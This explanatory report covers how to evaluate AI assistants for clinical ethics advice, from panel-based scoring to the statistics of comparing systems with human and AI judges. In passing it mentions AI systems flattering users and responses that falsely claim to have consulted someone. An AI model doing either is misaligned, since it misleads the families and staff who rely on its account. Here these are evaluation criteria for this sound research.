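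All ten models are now several generations old. In April 2026 Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reported results for 21 models on a different test of clinical reasoning. Scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and newer models generally did better. They still struggled at the start of a case, when information was limited. These results don't show whether newer models have stopped overreacting to irrelevant details. An evaluator comparing two current systems can check this by counting how often each system uses each point on the scale and comparing the counts with the panel's.

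### Consensus keys in situational judgement tests

Employers and medical schools use situational judgement tests to select applicants. A typical question describes a problem at work and asks the applicant to rate or rank several responses. The answer key usually comes from a panel, as in script concordance, but test makers look for consensus and often drop questions that divide the panel too much. Many tests also give partial credit for answers close to the key, for example by measuring the distance between an applicant's rating and the panel's average.

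Distance scoring answers the objection that Bland and colleagues raised, because +2 is now a smaller error than −2 when the panel chose +1. It still favors hedging, though by a smaller margin. In the three invented questions, the ethicists' average ratings are +0.9, −0.9 and 0. The system that always answers 0 is a total of 1.8 points away, while the system that gets the direction right but overstates it is 2.2 points away.

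Averages also hide disagreement. If five ethicists choose −2 and five choose +2, the average is 0, so a system that says the new fact makes no difference gets a perfect score although no ethicist agrees with it. Dropping divided questions prevents this but leaves out the contested cases. A consensus key is therefore better suited to professional duties on which most practitioners agree, such as not reading the records of patients they aren't treating.

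### Comparing the spread of answers

An AI system can give different answers when someone asks it the same question again. An evaluator can therefore put each question to a system many times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the panel's. A simple measure adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

distance = ½ × (|*q*₁ − *p*₁| + |*q*₂ − *p*₂| + |*q*₃ − *p*₃|)

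Here *p*₁ is the share of the panel that chose the first answer, and *q*₁ is the share of runs in which the system gave it. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the system never gives an answer that anyone on the panel chose.

This measure can reverse a ranking based on aggregate scoring. Suppose the panel splits 60–30–10:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average credit | Distance from panel |
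|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| System that never varies | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| System that varies | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.1 |

The credit for the varying system is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.72. Every run that gives a less popular answer lowers the average, so no system can score higher than one that always gives the top answer. A system whose answers matched the panel's shares would earn only 0.77. An evaluator who uses aggregate scoring to find the system that best represents a divided panel will therefore pick the one that never expresses the minority's view.

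Estimating a system's distance from the panel accurately takes many runs. With ten runs, a system whose true split matches the panel's 60–30–10 would still appear 0.15 away on average, just by chance. With 100 runs, this falls to about 0.05. A panel of ten people is also a small sample, so its shares are uncertain.

The spread of a system's answers also depends on technical settings. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with 24 experts who had answered 180 questions about pathology. The experts' answers were close together on 78.3% of the questions. When the researchers prompted each model five times, its answers were close together on 83% to 100% of the questions. Llama 3 reached 100% with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and about 90% at higher temperatures. These models are old, but the problem is general.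 If a developer can change a system's distance from the panel by adjusting its temperature, that distance doesn't measure how well the system understands the disagreement. The evaluator should test each system with the settings the hospital will use.

If AI models replace the panel, their answers may show the same narrow spread. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI-generated script concordance tests, with models in place of the experts. A panel of models that agree more than people do would give minority answers less credit, or none.

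### Should an adviser mirror a split?

A human panel can split 60–40 even if each member would give the same answer every time. A system that copies the split varies its own answers, giving one daughter System B's advice and the next daughter System A's. If both families are in the same situation, most people would call this arbitrary.

Varying the answer across runs to match the panel's split is also a poor strategy if there is a right answer that nobody can establish. By the earlier calculation, if each ethicist independently has a 60% chance of being right, a system that always sides with the six is right 69% of the time. A system that sides with the six in 60% of runs and with the other four in 40% is right only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.31).

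The best argument for variety is that many people may use the same assistant. Families who consult different ethicists hear different views, and some hear the minority's. If every family consults one assistant that always sides with the majority, they all hear only the view that 60% of ethicists hold, which could gradually change what families and hospital staff regard as normal. Random answers would preserve both views across the population, but each family would still hear only one.

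An assistant can instead tell every user that competent people disagree, and why. It could recommend that the daughter ask her father what he wants to know, while explaining that some ethicists would respect the wish he has already stated. Neither aggregate scoring nor the distance between spreads would credit the explanation, because both record only which option the assistant chose.

To measure this ability, an evaluator can ask each system for a recommendation and, separately, for an estimate of how the panel voted. Suppose the panel split 60–40 in favour of asking the father. System B always recommends asking him and estimates that 70% of the ethicists would agree, while System A always recommends writing the message and estimates that 95% would agree. System B's estimate is off by 10 percentage points and System A's is off by 55, since only 40% of the panel favoured writing the message.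 That would be evidence that System A doesn't recognise the disagreement, whether or not its recommendation is the better one.

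## How does clinical ethics consultation judge quality?

An AI assistant does part of a hospital ethics consultant's job when it explains why competent people disagree and leaves the decision to the family. Hospitals have relied on these consultants for decades and have had to judge their work without a set of correct answers to check it against.

### What an ethics consultant does

Patients, relatives and staff can ask for a consultation when they are uncertain or in conflict about values in a patient's care. *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, which the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) circulated as a draft in 2024 and has since published, describes the standard approach. The consultant reads the medical record, talks to the people involved and identifies the ethical question. They then set out the acceptable options, with reasons for each,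 and help people decide. Most recommendations concern the process, such as contacting the patient's daughter or holding another family meeting in a week.

More than 95% of US hospitals with at least 100 beds have an ethics consultation service. ASBH gives two estimates of annual consultations, 68,000 and 102,000. About 24% of consultants are physicians, 23% nurses and 10% chaplains. Only 8% have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% learned the work without formal supervision.

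Hospitals need a way to check ethics consultants' advice because bad advice can affect whether a patient lives or dies. The patient's outcome is usually a poor guide to the quality of the advice. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment at her request, her death doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

### A range of acceptable options

ASBH gives the example of a terminally ill patient who can make her own decisions and wants to stop life-sustaining treatment. Her family presses her to continue, and she agrees to wait for a while. Stopping now and waiting are both ethically acceptable. The consultant can explain to the family why her values matter, but should not push her towards either option. Consultants should advise against unethical proposals, and if only one option is justifiable, they should explain why the others are not. If several are acceptable, they should be careful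 about recommending one.

An evaluator can use the same idea by asking a panel which responses are acceptable as well as which one each member would choose. Here are invented answers from the ten ethicists about the daughter's request, with a response passing if at least eight find it acceptable:

| Response | Would choose it | Find it acceptable | Aggregate credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
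| Suggests asking the father first | 6 | 10 | 1 | Pass |
| Writes the message | 4 | 9 | 0.67 | Pass |
| Forges a cheerful letter from his doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

System A loses a third of the credit under aggregate scoring because it chose the less popular of two acceptable responses. With a pass mark, it would lose none, and the forgery would still fail.

To decide where the range of acceptable responses ends, consultants rely on professional codes, the law, the bioethics literature and hospital policy, and in a Catholic hospital also on Church directives. The same response could therefore pass in one hospital and fail in another. Ethicists can also disagree about where the range ends. If four of the ten ethicists thought that hiding a prognosis was always wrong, the panel would disagree about what is acceptable as well as what is best.

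When people cannot agree, consultants ask who has the authority to decide. In the daughter's case, that is her father, if he can still make decisions. Both groups of ethicists could accept this and still disagree about whether his earlier statement settles the matter.

### Four measures of quality and their weaknesses

The profession's standards list four domains of quality. In *Measuring Quality in Ethics Consultation* (2016), Bliss, Oppenlander and colleagues believed their study was the first to measure all four directly. They used weekly case conferences and surveys after consultations at one academic medical centre.

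**Ethicality** is how far care after a consultation conforms to established ethical standards, such as respecting a patient's decision to stop treatment. It comes closest to what an evaluator of AI wants to know, but ASBH found no widely available tool for measuring it. Many services present finished cases to the hospital's ethics committee for comment, a method ASBH acknowledges is subjective. Established standards also don't help choose between options they all permit.

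**Satisfaction** is easy to measure but can reward the wrong advice. *Ethics Consult Requestors Validate Value of Ethicists, Voice Concerns About Access* describes a patient with developmental disabilities whom doctors expected to recover fully from an acute illness. The patient considered their usual quality of life very good, but the family thought it was not worth returning to. A consultant who protected the patient's interests might get poor ratings from the family. ASBH now prefers to ask people whether they felt heard and whether the process was fair. An AI system that flatters its users could still make them feel heard.

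**Resolution of the conflict** can also be a misleading measure of quality. A conflict may end because the weaker party gives up, and a family may go on disagreeing after an excellent consultation. ASBH suggests asking participants whether the consultant dealt with the conflict appropriately. This is fairer to the consultant, but it has the same problems as satisfaction surveys.

**Education** is what staff learn from the consultation. Services usually measure it by asking the staff, who may overestimate how much they learned. Staff can also learn a lot from a case that went badly for the patient.

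ASBH concludes that the field has not yet found outcomes that are both meaningful and measurable. Hospitals sometimes solve this problem by measuring a process instead. For example, pneumonia caused by ventilators is now so rare that intensive care units learn little from counting cases. They check instead whether staff follow precautions known to prevent it. Ethics services record whether the consultant met the patient, reviewed the medical record and identified the right decision-maker, but nobody has shown that these steps lead to better consultations. ASBH rejects the length of the consultant's note as a measure for the same reason.

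*Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations* (Yoon, Ong and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 104 articles and found that assessment was piecemeal, with no shared minimum standards.

### Rating the written record

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, developed a tool that avoids outcomes altogether. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues (2016), in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, describe how raters judge a consultation from its written record. They look at four elements, which the right-hand column applies to the daughter's request:

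| Element | What a good record might contain |
|---|---|
| Ethics question | Whether the father has chosen not to know, as well as how to word the message |
| Information about the case | What he said and when, whether he can make decisions, and whether he has affairs to settle |
| Ethical analysis | Reasons for following his stated wish, weighed against reasons to check it |
| Conclusion or recommendation | Which options are acceptable, and what the daughter could do next |

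The rater then gives the whole record one of four levels, from poor to strong, and the top two count as acceptable. MoReBench instead adds up about 23 weighted criteria. A holistic rating lets the rater fail a thorough record for one serious error, such as letting the wrong person decide, but two raters can weigh the elements differently without anyone noticing.

Magnus's *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* reports that the tool's inter-rater reliability was 43% on the four levels and 74% for pass or fail. If these are raw percentages of agreement, and raters used each rating equally often, correcting for chance would give kappas of about 0.24 and 0.48, so the pass-or-fail rating would still be more reliable.

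In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation Records*, Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018) gave 28 ethics consultants a six-session online course in which they rated and discussed one or two records per session. The training brought their ratings closer to scores that experts had set, but only a minority reached the target of 80% accuracy. The consultants were generally better at telling acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at choosing the exact quality level, and they recognised strong and poor records more easily than those in between.

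The pass mark falls between the two middle levels, where raters had the most trouble. Trained raters can probably identify a very bad response reliably, but a borderline one needs several independent ratings. Two good systems would also be hard to rank on this scale, because both might produce mostly acceptable records and raters would disagree about the finer differences.

High accuracy would show only that raters had learned to agree with the experts. Magnus asks whether a written record is a valid way to judge a consultation, and calls for research comparing the tool's scores with other measures. A consultant who handled a family meeting badly can still write a good account of it. This is less of a problem with AI systems, because the evaluator can usually read the entire conversation instead of the adviser's summary.

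### Simulations, portfolios and an exam

Interpersonal skill is hard to judge from a written record, so the Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) tool has a trained rater watch a video of a consultant handling a simulated case (*Developing an Evaluation Tool for Assessing Clinical Ethics Consultation Skills*). The rater marks specific behaviours, beginning with whether the consultants identify themselves and their role. Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* lists three possible marks for each behaviour: "Done", "Not Done" and "Done Incorrectly". "Done Incorrectly" would be a useful category for AI, since naming the wrong decision-maker is a worse mistake than not mentioning one.

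People who want to use ACES must show that they can rate correctly. *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation?*, by Wasson, Adams and colleagues, describes how a committee set the pass mark for one case on the training website. The committee estimated how likely a minimally competent person was to get each of 31 items right. The estimates averaged 80%, or 24.8 items, and the committee chose a pass mark of 24. This standard applies to raters, not consultants, and doesn't show how closely two qualified raters would agree on a new case.

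In *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Fins, Kodish and colleagues (2016) assessed consultants by scoring 23 portfolios of their work. They found the method feasible, and the scores varied fairly widely. According to Magnus, the raters did not receive consistent training. Candidates who passed were invited to an oral examination, and Magnus thought it might have been a mistake to set a pass mark so early. People who had failed would be reluctant to take the examination, so nobody could find out whether they would have done well. An evaluator who drops an AI system after one preliminary test has the same problem, and could avoid it by putting a few failed systems through the full comparison.

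The profession introduced certification in 2018, based on a multiple-choice exam. ASBH concedes that the exam doesn't directly assess skills, only the knowledge behind them. A high score would be even weaker evidence of skill in an AI system, because a model can be much better at answering multiple-choice medical questions than at judging uncertain cases.

### AI systems on clinical ethics cases

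Most tests of AI in clinical ethics cover only the final recommendation. The October 2026 audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues also measured how consistently each of five models answered 60 yes-or-no dilemmas over three runs. The models agreed with one another 79% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer between runs, although Claude refused to answer one case. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%.

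Llama, which often gave a different answer from all the others, answered yes 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others. Judging from the published counts of how the models split, the other four agreed with one another 86% to 88% of the time, not far below the 90% agreement between two runs of DeepSeek-R1. An evaluator who ran each system only once could easily mistake a system's inconsistency for a difference between systems.

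The audit had no answer key, and none of the three researchers who prepared the cases was a trained ethicist. The typical scenario was 18 words long, which gave the models almost no information to weigh, and they had nobody to question. Models agreed on 80% of comparisons in cases the researchers had labelled hard and 75% in those labelled easy. There were only eight hard cases, so this difference means little, but it provides no evidence that the labels identified the cases on which models disagree.

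The 2025 study of patient autonomy by Mugu and colleagues shows why the first element of the Veterans Affairs tool matters. In the case of the nine-year-old with a broken elbow, Gemini was first asked whether the surgeon could proceed, and it answered yes because surgery was in the child's interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the question as whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no because her parents had not consented. The new wording had identified the ethical question for Gemini. A consultant has to identify the ethical question unaided, and so would an assistant answering the daughter.

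Such changes brought the models much closer to the physicians' majority, but the researchers adjusted the prompts and measured the improvement on the same cases, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. All three models are also several generations old.

Some studies have had ethicists judge longer answers. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) asked six ethicists to rate GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, and clarity was rated highest. The ethicists rated only GPT-4, so the study doesn't show whether a human consultant would have scored higher.

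University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* compares five chatbots with one ethicist, Kenneth Goodman. In one scenario, the chatbots' suggestions included deferring to the hospital's ethics committee or the patient's physicians. Goodman said that only a surrogate, someone with authority to speak for the patient, could make the decision. This is an established standard in US hospitals, so an evaluator could treat deferring to the committee or physicians as an error. Another scenario asked whether a chatbot could itself act as a patient's surrogate. Four chatbots rejected the idea and the fifth wouldn't answer, while Goodman thought it might be possible if the chatbot conveyed the patient's likely wishes rather than its own opinion. An evaluator would have no reason to mark the chatbots down for differing from Goodman here, because the question is open and his is only one expert's view.

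No published study seems to have made a blinded comparison of AI systems and hospital ethics consultants on the same real cases. The nearest substitutes use newspaper advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot study in which people experienced in ethical decision-making compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from his column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would not determine which advice seemed more useful. But a columnist answers a single letter and never meets the other people in the dispute.

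A hospital could run a better test by giving consultants and AI systems the same case file and asking each for a record in a standard format. Trained raters would then score the records without knowing who had written them. The test would compare their written analysis fairly, but would leave out what a consultant learns by talking to people.

### What an evaluator can borrow

The four elements can be scored separately. Suppose System B identifies the ethical question in 90% of cases and System A in 60%, but their recommendations are acceptable equally often. A single overall score could hide this difference. The difference matters because a system that misses the question may fail when the user words a request badly.

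The reliability figures are also a reason to set a threshold before attempting a ranking. The evaluator can first check how often each system responds outside the acceptable range, and compare the systems' finer qualities only if both rates are low enough. If both systems pass but raters cannot agree on those qualities, the hospital can reasonably choose on other grounds, such as cost.

Process standards are useful as long as the evaluator doesn't mistake them for proof of quality. In the daughter's case, a rater could check whether each system asked about missing facts and recognised whose decision it was. These checks can continue after the hospital chooses a system. According to ASBH's *Use Case*, the ethics service at Children's Hospital Los Angeles already audits its consultations against the society's published standards. A hospital could audit a sample of its assistant's conversations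 in the same way.

### Where the comparison with consultants fails

A consultant could visit the father, ask what he wants to know and notice whether he hesitates. An AI system has only the daughter's account, which may be incomplete or self-serving, and System B can only suggest that someone talk to him. Raters should therefore judge whether a response reflects how limited the system's information is, and should fail any response that falsely claims the system consulted someone.

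Consultants also know their hospital. They may know that staff on one ward discourage frank talk about dying, or which chaplain the family trusts. A hospital can give an assistant its written policies, but much of this knowledge isn't written down.

Finally, a consultant is accountable for their advice. It goes into the patient's record under the consultant's name, and the ethics committee may review it. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, quoted in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, worries that staff who dislike a consultant's answers will turn to AI, which is easier to ignore and less likely to challenge them. That risk would remain even if an AI assistant scored well on written cases, and the hospital would still have to name someone to review the assistant's advice and answer to families when it is wrong.

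## How many cases and judges does it take to tell two systems apart?

In the earlier example, judges preferred System A in 120 of 200 comparisons, a win rate of 60%. Another 200 comparisons would probably give a slightly different figure, so the evaluator should report a confidence interval, a range of win rates compatible with the votes. For *n* independent votes and a win rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. Here the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The interval excludes 50%, which suggests that judges do prefer A.

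Now suppose that the 200 votes came from only 40 cases, with five judges reading each. As with a jury of AI models, correlated votes on the same case add less information than independent ones. The design effect, which has the same form as the denominator in the formula for the effective number of judges, is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance (the square of the standard error):

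design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of judges per case and ρ is the correlation between two judges' votes on the same case. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, and the 200 votes are worth about 77 independent ones. The interval widens to between 49% and 71%, which includes 50%, so the same 120 votes no longer show that judges prefer A.

Cases can form clusters too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Ten versions of the daughter's request would also form a cluster, and an evaluator who counted them as ten separate cases would be too confident in the result.

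### More cases or more judges per case?

With the same correlation of 0.4, here are four ways to collect 200 votes:

| Cases | Judges per case | 95% interval for a 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 53% to 67% |
| 100 | 2 | 52% to 68% |
| 40 | 5 | 49% to 71% |
| 20 | 10 | 45% to 75% |

Adding cases usually helps more than adding judges per case. With 40 cases, even an unlimited number of judges would leave an interval of about 50% to 70%, because the choice of cases would still be partly luck. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, in real ratings, studies with one rating for each document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings for each of half as many documents.

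The number of votes required depends mostly on the smallest lead the evaluator wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, an evaluator needs about 194 independent votes. A win rate of 55% requires about 780. If five judges vote on each case and their votes on the same case have a correlation of 0.4, detecting the 60% win rate takes about 500 votes on 100 cases.

Using more judges per case is worthwhile when cases are expensive to prepare. The most efficient number is roughly √(*C*(1 − ρ)/ρ), where *C* is the cost of preparing a case divided by the cost of a vote. If an expert-written dilemma costs as much as ten votes and ρ is 0.4, that is about four judges per case.

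Many ratings per item are also worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know how opinion divides, not just which system wins. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to compare a model with a slightly worse copy. On conversations rated for safety, measures that compared the whole spread of ratings could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings, but only if each conversation had 40 to 100 raters. On toxic comments, where they scored models against the majority label, one rater per comment was enough.

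The total number of judges also matters. A judge who slightly favours System A will do so across cases, so one person's votes on different cases are correlated. This increases the design effect by the correlation multiplied by one less than the number of cases per judge. If the same five people read all 40 cases and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect rises from 2.6 to 4.55 and the interval widens to 46–74%. Pandita and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of dependence made results look more significant than they were. In the toxicity data, allowing for it raised the number of ratings needed for the majority-label measure from 500 to 2,500.

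### Generalizability theory

A design effect summarises dependence in one or two correlations. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the sources of variation so that an evaluator can predict how other designs would perform. Researchers usually use it to measure students, treating the tasks and raters as samples from larger groups, as in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025). In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) uses it to measure AI systems instead.

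The theory treats each score as an overall average plus separate effects for the system, the case, the judge, each combination of these, and the particular run. A run is one repetition of the same judgement. If both systems face the same cases and judges, a hard case or a severe judge lowers both scores equally and cancels out. What remains is the error in comparing systems:

σ²_error = σ²_sc/*n*_c + σ²_sj/*n*_j + σ²_scj/(*n*_c*n*_j) + σ²_e/(*n*_c*n*_j*n*_r)

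reliability = σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_error)

- σ²_s is the variance between systems.
- σ²_sc is the variance from systems doing better on some cases than others.
- σ²_sj is the variance from judges favouring different systems.
- σ²_scj is the variance specific to a combination of system, case and judge.
- σ²_e is the variance between repeated runs.
- *n*_c, *n*_j and *n*_r are the numbers of cases, judges and runs.

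The evaluator estimates these variances in a pilot study in which every judge reads every case, then puts other values of *n* into the formula. The pilot needs at least two judges because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains, the evaluator can't separate a judge's errors from real differences between responses using data from only one AI judge and one prompt.

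With only two systems, σ²_s is estimated from a single difference, so the reliability figure is almost useless. Anand prefers to use the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant, about 1.96√(2σ²_error). A true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be about 43% larger.

Suppose a pilot on a five-point scale gives σ²_sc = 0.40, σ²_sj = 0.05, σ²_scj = 0.30 and σ²_e = 0.20. These three designs each use 200 readings per system:

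| Design | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| One judge reads 200 cases | 0.65 points |
| Five judges all read the same 40 cases | 0.42 points |
| Five judges read 40 different cases each | 0.33 points |

In the last design, the formula divides its final two terms by the 200 readings. The first design has the most cases but is the worst, because a single judge's preference for one system never averages out. Even with unlimited cases, the figure would still be 0.62 points. The last design is the best because it has many cases and several judges, though it doesn't show how the judges disagree on a given case.

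Anand measured this limit with nine AI judges and 42 combinations of model and prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, a single judge scoring responses from 0 to 5 could not reach a reliability of 0.8, however many questions the evaluator used. With 30 questions, the evaluator would need 25 judges like these to reach 0.8, or five using only current models.

When four judges instead compared pairs of responses, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986. But it was this high partly because the systems were so different, with win rates from 10% to 87% against a common opponent. For two similar systems, one judge and 805 questions could only establish differences of 9.8 percentage points or more. Even unlimited questions would lower that minimum only to about 9 points, based on the published variances. A hospital choosing between two good assistants should therefore use several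 judges even for pairwise comparisons.

Ignoring differences between judges can also make larger studies more misleading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated evaluations based on Chatbot Arena votes. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's view. On a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Some of that 43.8% would cancel when comparing two systems. The rest comes from judges favouring different systems, but Messing's model doesn't separate the two parts.

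### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory estimates how much judges vary as a group, while the many-facet Rasch model estimates the severity of each one. It does so together with the difficulty of each case and the standing of each system:

ln[P(*k* + 1)/P(*k*)] = θ_s − α_j − δ_c − τ_k

P(*k*) is the probability that judge *j* gives system *s* a mark of *k* on case *c*. θ_s is the system's standing, α_j is the judge's severity, and δ_c is how hard it is to earn high marks on the case. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to move from mark *k* to the next one up. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same equation for ratings of summaries, but replaces the term for the case with one for the quality being rated.

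Suppose System B's standing is 1.0, the case's difficulty is 0.3, and the threshold between marks of 3 and 4 is 0. For a judge with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.2. If this judge gives either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 55%. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, it is 77%. The model can therefore correct the scores if the lenient judge read more of System B's responses. But the judges' readings must overlap. If one judge read only System A and another only System B, on different cases, the model could not separate a difference between the systems from a difference in the judges' severity.

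The correction can be large for AI judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 AI judges marked the same essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and their severity varied by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On another set of essays, the spread was 15% to 33% of the scale for AI judges and about 1% for two trained people.

### When severity is a moral view

Both methods treat differences between judges as a nuisance, but in ethics a judge may be severe only about certain conduct. Suppose 20 of 100 cases involve deception, and one ethicist marks those responses two points lower than her colleagues do but agrees with them on the other 80. The Rasch model assigns her a single severity, equivalent to roughly 0.4 points, and raises all her marks by that amount, which is too much on the 80 cases and far too little on the 20. A standard check of how well her marks fit the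 model may also flag her as erratic, although she applied one principle consistently.

An evaluator can detect this by subtracting another term, φ_jt, from the right-hand side of the equation. This term represents judge *j*'s extra severity on cases of type *t*. For this ethicist, it would be large for deception and near zero for other types of case. As with groups of judges, the evaluator should check that a pattern found in one half of the cases reappears in the other half.

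Labelling the cases may not be enough. If System A deceives the father and System B doesn't, a judge who objects to deception will mark down only System A. The evaluator then has to record what each response did as well as what the case was about. Otherwise the judge's objection to deception adds to σ²_sj or σ²_scj, which count as error in generalizability theory.

Counting disagreement among judges as error makes sense if the aim is to estimate the average view of ethicists in general, because a larger panel estimates that average more precisely. But, as with the intraclass correlation, a precise average doesn't mean that the judges agree.

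### How to report that neither system is clearly ahead

Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two systems are equal. Suppose System A wins 21 of 40 independent comparisons in one study and 412 of 800 in another. Neither result differs significantly from 50%, but the 90% interval for A's win rate is 40% to 65% in the first study and 49% to 54% in the second. Only the second study rules out a large difference.

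An equivalence test makes this distinction explicit. Before collecting votes, the evaluator chooses a range of win rates, such as 45% to 55%, in which any difference between the systems would be too small to matter. The systems count as equivalent at the 5% significance level if the whole 90% interval lies inside that range. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end of the range separately at the 5% level. The study with 800 votes passes, and the one with 40 is inconclusive. With this range, an evaluator needs about 860 independent votes for an 80% chance of showing that two equal systems are equivalent.

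Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision because it determines how large a difference in the treatment of families the hospital is willing to ignore. An evaluator who chose it after seeing the results could widen it until the systems passed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses equivalence bounds to check whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. A hospital could do the same by having judges compare two sets of System A's responses without knowing that both came from one system. If one set won 58% of the time, a 58% win rate for System A over System B would be little evidence that the systems differ.

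An overall result can also hide differences that cancel out. In Kaplan's preliminary tests, the average across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them clearly did. The evaluator should therefore test important types of case separately and correct for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can apply that correction and calculate clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

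Rare failures need a separate calculation. If a system gives no unacceptable responses in *n* independent cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit is about 7% for 40 cases and 1.5% for 200, and adding judges does not lower it.

With more than two systems, an evaluator can report each system's rank set, the range of positions it could hold given the data. If System A is clearly better than two of four other systems and not clearly worse than any, its rank set is 1 to 3. Rank sets can be very wide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank set of 1 to 29. When only two systems are compared and the votes cannot separate them, both have the rank set 1 to 2. This may mean that they are equal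 or that there are too few votes, so the evaluator should add an equivalence test.

### Correcting AI judges with human votes

AI judges can read thousands of cases, but extra votes don't remove a bias they share. Prediction-powered inference measures the bias on a small sample that people have also judged, then subtracts it:

corrected win rate = AI judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − AI judge's rate on the shared sample)

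Suppose an AI judge prefers System A in 66% of 2,000 cases. People and the AI judge both read another 200 cases, where people prefer A 58% of the time and the AI judge 65%. The corrected win rate is 66 + (58 − 65) = 59%. If the AI judge and the people disagreed on 30 of the 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the human votes alone. Reaching 5.7 points with human votes alone would take about 290 cases. The AI votes alone would have given 66% with a margin of 2 points, but that estimate is probably too high.

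If an AI judge disagreed with people on 50 of the 200 cases, using its votes would make the estimate slightly less precise than using the human votes alone. Newer versions of the method therefore give the AI judge less weight when it predicts human votes badly.

In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues used the method to build rank sets for 12 models from Chatbot Arena and compared them with a ranking from 6,336 human votes. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely position differed from the human ranking for seven models, including the top two. Correcting GPT-4's judgments with 990 human votes reduced this to three. The AI-only rank sets were narrower than the corrected ones, so they indicated more certainty despite being less accurate. Combining AI judgments with the 990 human votes gave better results than those votes alone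 when the judge was GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but not when it was the weaker GPT-3.5.

The method assumes that the human-judged cases are drawn at random from the same pool as the rest. If people judge only the easy cases, they will measure the bias on those cases instead of the bias across all cases. The correction also moves the result towards the views of the people who judged the cases, so physicians and patients could produce different corrected rankings.

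*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search engines, where people label individual documents but each score is for a whole query. A method by Sargent and colleagues lets evaluators use earlier votes to choose which systems to compare next, which ordinary prediction-powered inference does not allow. In large samples, their method is never less precise than using human votes alone, and in simulations it cut costs by up to 53%. However, Sargent and colleagues also proved that an imperfect AI judge cannot fully replace continued human voting on randomly chosen pairs.

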